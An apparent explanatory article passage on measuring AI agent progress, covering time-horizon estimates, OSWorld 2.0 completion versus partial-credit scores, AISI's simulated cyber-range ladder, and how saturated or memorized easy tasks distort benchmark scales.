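A long horizon on a benchmark doesn't guarantee similar results at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam extrapolated the horizons from a general index of ability instead of using METR's own measurements of those models. Still, a gap in this direction is unsurprising because METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

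### Partial credit

Testers can also get more information from each task by giving partial credit. The first OSWorld marked every task as passed or failed. In a job of an hour or two, that would give the same zero to an agent that achieved nothing and one that forgot a final check. OSWorld 2.0 therefore reports both a completion rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent satisfied every point the grader checks (27 on average), and a partial score, which is the average credit over all tasks.

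In the June 2026 paper, the best agent finished 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. Scores on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard were much higher by early December. The last column shows the average credit on unfinished tasks, calculated from the completion rate and the partial-credit score, since a finished task earns full credit.

| Agent | Tasks finished | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
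|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, best entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (June) | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

The completion rate is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a job and use the result as is. An expense claim with every field filled in correctly is useless if the agent never submits it. The partial score helps a developer see whether an agent is improving, especially when it completes almost no tasks. It may also interest someone who plans to finish the work by hand, although the missing part could be the hardest.

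The two scores can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks.

Completion also falls quickly as tasks get longer. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any of the longer ones. Their partial scores on the longest tasks remained high, so the agents were still doing much of the work.

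Part of such a drop can occur simply because an agent has more chances to fail when a task has more points. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of satisfying each point, independently of the others. It will finish about 44% of tasks with 27 points but only 19% of tasks with 54, even though it does each part equally well. Real agents don't fail independently. If they did, an agent that finished 44% of tasks with 27 points each would have a partial score of 97%, far above the 77.7% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5's failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps because one early mistake spoils many later points.

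The newest scores show a clear gain since June, but its size is uncertain. The leaderboard has a second, lower entry for Claude Opus 5 with the same effort level and tool setting, at 31.4% of tasks finished and 68.3% partial credit. The higher entry's exact completion rate is 44.33%, which isn't possible in a single run of 108 tasks, since 47 successes would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. The tester may have left out some tasks (43 out of 97 would fit) or averaged several runs.

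The limit on steps also matters. When Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step, it finished 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5, which could combine several actions in one step, finished 13% under all three limits. A tester who used only the 150-step limit would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

### A ladder of simulated networks

For some abilities, it is easier to vary the difficulty by changing the environment than by changing the task. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can carry out a complete cyberattack on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built by experts. A model has to get through a series of linked stages, so the institute can see how far it gets as well as whether it finishes. With a set of ranges from weakly to strongly defended, a harder range can still separate models that all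 complete an easier one.

Models progressed quickly through these levels in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest range without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never done so.

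The hardest range, a hardened company network with no planted way in, showed a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that the small network might have missed. The results don't show how the models would do against a company whose security staff were watching, because nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The success rate no longer distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, so the institute needs a harder range, or the same one with active defenders.

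Difficulty levels show the order in which models succeed, but not how much harder one level is than another. Two ranges completed eight months apart could differ slightly or enormously in difficulty. AISI also estimates time horizons for separate cybersecurity tasks, which puts progress on a continuous scale. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had reduced this to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, and later models exceeded that trend.

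### When the easy end changes

Old, easy tasks can become misleading even if nobody edits them, because they have often been public the longest and models are more likely to have trained on their solutions. Suppose the model with the 60-minute horizon has memorized some of the 15-minute tasks and now solves 90% of them instead of 77%. It still solves 23% of the 4-hour tasks, but a curve through the two points puts its horizon at 90 minutes. For a model near the ceiling, the same kind of gain can shorten the horizon, as it did when METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks. Testers should publish the success rate at each level along with the horizon, so readers can see which tasks caused a change.

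Removing easy tasks, as Terminal-Bench does with saturated ones, changes the scale too. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the builders then remove 20 that every agent passes. The agent now passes 40 of 80, so its score falls from 60% to 50% even though its ability hasn't changed.

The smaller set costs less to run and separates strong agents more clearly. But it can no longer show whether a new model has become worse at tasks that earlier models did reliably, and weaker agents may score near zero. Builders could keep the solved tasks as a separate level and run them less often. The main score would then cover the harder tasks, and the separate level would still allow comparison with older results.
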